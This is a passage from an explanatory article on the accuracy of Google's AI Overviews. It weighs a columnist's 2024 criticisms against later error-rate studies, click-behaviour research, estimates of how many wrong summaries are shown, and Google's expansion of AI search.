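The claim about uncommon queries fits the rocks question, which Reid said practically no one had asked Google before the screenshots spread. It fits the pizza question less well, because cheese sliding off is an ordinary cooking problem, and wondering how an instant camera works is even more ordinary. Reid had also invited people in her launch announcement to ask "whatever's on your mind", including complex questions with all their nuances, so Google can't treat every unusual query as an unfair test.

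Even if Google was entirely right about the viral answers, its reply doesn't rebut McCracken's main argument, because he had already agreed that they weren't typical. The fixes don't address his argument either, since neither of his own queries was nonsensical and nothing suggests that satire caused the flaws in the answers. Filters for jokes and silly questions would mostly remove errors that readers could catch for themselves, along with the public reminders that he valued.

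Google said it was using feedback to improve the system, but users can report only the mistakes they notice. In Google's own 2023 research, even evaluators who were looking for errors caught fewer when the prose was fluent.

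## What later evidence says about his warnings

When McCracken wrote about the glue and rocks answers in May 2024, nobody outside Google could say how often AI Overviews were wrong. Several groups have since tried to find out, and their results mostly support his view that the dull errors matter more than the funny ones. There is much less evidence for his fear that sloppy answers would damage Google.

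### How often overviews are wrong

Oumi, an AI start-up, tested the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews for The New York Times, whose article also appeared in The Star as *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026). Oumi searched Google for the answers to 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI built to test AI systems, and used its own AI to grade the overviews. They were right 85 per cent of the time in October 2025 and 91 per cent in February 2026, by which time Google had upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

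The mistakes the article describes are not funny. One overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. Another linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's list of members, which includes the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but said there was no record of his induction. A reader would have to know the answer already or open the list to notice this mistake.

A Google spokesperson said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. The second objection is stronger, since few people ask when Yo-Yo Ma joined a hall of fame, and the error rate for everyday questions could be quite different. Oumi's AI grader could also make mistakes. The improvement is harder to dismiss because Oumi used the same benchmark both times.

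For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis entered 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in spring 2026 and got 7,583 overviews. A language model split these into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages Google cited. Of all the claims, 11 per cent lacked support, including 7 per cent that no cited page mentioned and 2.7 per cent that a cited page contradicted. One overview said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, although its source explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

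This study measured whether the cited pages supported the claims, not whether the claims were true. A claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't mention it, and the page itself can be wrong. The researchers also did not check claims against social media posts and videos, which Google often cites. They calculated that the share of unsupported claims could fall to about 5 per cent if that material backed up every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited it.

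McCracken complained that the instant-camera answer was incomplete, not that it was false. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues came closest to testing for this in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). In September 2026 they put 3,611 health questions to Google, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, graded the overviews against physicians' lists of what a good answer should and shouldn't contain. The overviews earned 54 per cent of the available points for accuracy and 22 per cent for completeness. Even on accuracy, 89 per cent of the lost points were for missing content.

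For 2,065 of the questions, the physicians had named a specific false or potentially harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check a patient's blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. In this group, 22 per cent of the overviews made at least one such claim. That figure covers only questions where the physicians had foreseen a particular mistake, so it is not an error rate for all health searches. The overviews gave suitably urgent advice on 95 per cent of the emergency questions. The physicians had written their lists for slightly longer chatbot answers, which probably lowered the completeness score. But bad advice about blood tests is as easy to miss as a gap in an explanation of Polaroid film, and it could do far more harm.

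The two university studies reached different results on how well Google's sources support its health answers. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* put the share of health claims that were supported at 95 per cent, while Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited pages supported only 57 per cent of statements with citations. The studies used different checking software, and the first study's health figure comes from only 74 overviews of trending topics. The second study used longer and more complicated questions, and Google's error rate evidently depends a great deal on what people ask.

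Tests of chatbots have found much higher error rates, but for different products and tasks. Fortune (2025) reported that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI tools, including Google's Gemini chatbot, excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Together the tools answered more than 60 per cent of the queries incorrectly. This is weak evidence about AI Overviews, which summarise pages that a search engine has already found.

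Google has not fully solved the problem of data voids either. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published a blog post that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a championship he had made up. A day later, Google named him first when he searched for the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists. Google's spokesperson replied that most such examples were unrealistic searches. The hot dog search is unrealistic, but a search for an expert in an obscure trade is not, and a self-appointed expert could use the same trick.

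### How many wrong answers that could mean

Measured figures now allow a rough check of McCracken's point that even a tiny error rate would affect millions of people. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, according to The New York Times. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reported that 18 per cent of the Google searches in its sample produced an AI summary. Oumi's latest test found 9 per cent of answers wrong. Multiplying the three gives:

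5 trillion × 0.18 × 0.09 = 81 billion wrong overviews a year, or about 222 million a day.

This estimate assumes that overviews are as common worldwide today as they were for a panel of American adults in March 2025, and that Google makes mistakes on ordinary queries as often as on SimpleQA questions. It counts overviews shown. Some users will ignore the summary or spot the error, so it doesn't measure how many people were misled.

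The total depends considerably on the assumptions. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, calculated 225 billion false summaries a year from the same error rate, which implies that half of all searches produce an overview. But McCracken's argument doesn't need a total that large. If the true error rate were a hundredth of Oumi's, Google would still show more than 2 million wrong overviews a day.

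### Whether readers check

Americans say they are fairly wary of these summaries. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* describes an August 2025 survey of 5,153 adults, in which 65 per cent said they came across AI summaries at least sometimes. Among people who had seen them, 53 per cent had at least some trust in the information, including only 6 per cent who trusted it a lot, while 46 per cent had little or no trust in it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2026 survey in which 60 per cent of adults said they read AI search summaries and 30 per cent said they did not.

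Few people seem to act on their doubts by opening the sources. In March 2025, Pew recorded the browsing of 900 adults who had agreed to share it. They clicked on a cited source in 1 per cent of visits to search pages with an AI summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent when there was no summary. They stopped browsing altogether after 26 per cent of visits to pages with a summary and 16 per cent of visits to pages without one.

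These figures alone don't show that the summaries caused the difference. Google tends to show overviews for questions, and someone who wants a single fact may not need to open a page. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, found that the gap remained after they accounted for query length, query wording and differences between users, but they made no causal claim because Pew had only observed people's behaviour.

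In early 2026, Agarwal and Sen recruited more than 1,000 people to install a browser extension that removed AI Overviews for a randomly chosen group. Over two weeks, showing an overview cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8 per cent and increased searches without any click by 34.5 per cent.

Errors in an overview are more serious when readers click fewer links, because many would discover those errors on other pages. Someone who opens two articles about instant cameras may find the detail that the overview left out, and someone who sees two different dates for the Marley museum may look for a third source.

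McCracken had listed ordinary links among Google's precautions, and they can help even when nobody clicks on them. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, learned from a news story that the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and asked Google when it had happened. He was confused to read in the overview that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, but a headline directly below contradicted it by mentioning "Hulk Hogan's Death".

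Opening the cited pages wouldn't always show whether an answer was right. In Oumi's test, accuracy improved between October and February, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37 to 56 per cent. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the sources supported an overview and how accurate it was, so readers can't treat links as a sign that an answer is right.

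The loss of visits could also weaken the sources. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites research that found overviews cut traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15 per cent. Roger Lynch, chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, told his teams to plan as if they would get no visitors from search, according to On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*. If publishers produce less as a result, Google will have fewer good pages to summarise and readers will have fewer to check. How far this will go is still uncertain.

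None of the click data shows what people believed afterwards. Users who didn't click may have known the answer was wrong or checked it somewhere else, and some who clicked may have wanted to buy something rather than check the answer. To test McCracken's fear fully, researchers would have to show people real errors from overviews, then track who believed them and whether those people passed them on.

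### Google's reputation and its place in the race

Google did not become more cautious about AI in search after 2024. In June 2025 it was introducing AI Mode, a separate search page that works like a chatbot, across the United States (Marini, 2025, *A closer look inside AI Mode*). According to a TechCrunch headline from that July, listed in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), AI Mode had 100 million users in the United States and India, and AI Overviews had 2 billion a month. By May 2026, AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users, according to Liz Reid.

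That month Google also redesigned its search box. According to All Things Considered's *Ask AI or just Google it?*, the new box expands for long questions and accepts pictures, videos and files. Users can also ask Google to repeat a task at regular intervals, such as looking for theatre tickets. Pew Research Center's *Google announces changes to Search* (2026) explained that some queries open an interactive AI page where people can ask follow-up questions. "Google Search is AI Search through and through," Reid said. Just over three years earlier, McCracken had called the company "skittish" about putting anything like ChatGPT into its search engine.

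Some experienced users were impressed. In September 2025 Willison called AI Mode "genuinely really good" and much faster than a similar search with ChatGPT. A columnist for The Star wrote in *5 ways AI search beats an old-school Google search* (2026) that the feature's tendency to make things up had been off-putting, but a year later the columnist was "a convert". The columnist got better results by telling Google to work with a small amount of information instead of searching the whole web. That advice was also sensible for ChatGPT in 2023, and it suggests that AI Mode was still less dependable as an ordinary search engine.

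Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2025 that overviews were producing "over 10% more queries" of the types that trigger them, according to *Google's AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (2025). Agarwal and Sen found no effect on how often people searched. Both could be right, because their two-week study may have been too short for habits to change and Pichai's figure covered only certain queries. Neither result suggests that bad answers were driving people away.

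Heavy use doesn't show that overviews have a good reputation. Google dominates search and shows them to people who never asked for them, so many will keep seeing them whatever they think of the quality. Agarwal and Sen's survey is more informative because they compared people who had overviews with people who did not. They found no measurable difference in how users rated the quality of their searches or the ease of finding information. This counts against McCracken's fear, at least over two weeks, but it is also a poor result for a feature Google introduced to make searching easier.

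When Google announced the new search box, Sarah T. Roberts, who directs a centre for internet research at UCLA, again brought up the early mistakes about glue and rocks. The child-safety organisation Common Sense Media (2026) made a more serious criticism. It found that both AI Overviews and AI Mode missed clear signs of suicidal thoughts, and warned that the answers often fail in ways young users may be unable to detect. AI Mode was better at recognising some kinds of crisis, so the organisation suggested that Google already had safer technology it could use. If that is right, it supports McCracken's criticism that Google seemed too willing to accept poor answers.

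His remark that many people saw Google as lagging behind its competitors is now out of date. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) described Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI work, as "still the one to beat" and said Gemini was quickly taking users from OpenAI. Google has since released Gemini 4, whose versions Willison has compared, and it is among the strongest model families available to the public. The embarrassments of 2023 and 2024 did not stop Google from catching up. It is harder to say whether its haste helped, because better models and a huge existing audience could explain the recovery on their own.

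### McCracken's newsletter in 2026

McCracken's Plugged In newsletter returned to Google in May 2026 with Fast Company's *Demis Hassabis isn’t shying away from AI’s biggest questions* (2026). A reposted copy has no byline, though he is the newsletter's regular writer. It opens by observing that Google has used its annual developer conferences for a decade to say that the AI age has arrived and that it aims to lead it. That year's three-hour presentation was so packed with news that it "threatened to explode". The opening gently mocks Google's eagerness without judging its accuracy, and it doesn't show that McCracken has changed his mind about AI Overviews.

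Another Fast Company piece from the same week, *Google DeepMind’s Tulsee Doshi says AI’s next phase depends on user trust* (2026), sounds closer to McCracken's concerns, but Mark Sullivan wrote it for a different newsletter, AI Decoded. Sullivan had criticised the launch of Bard.
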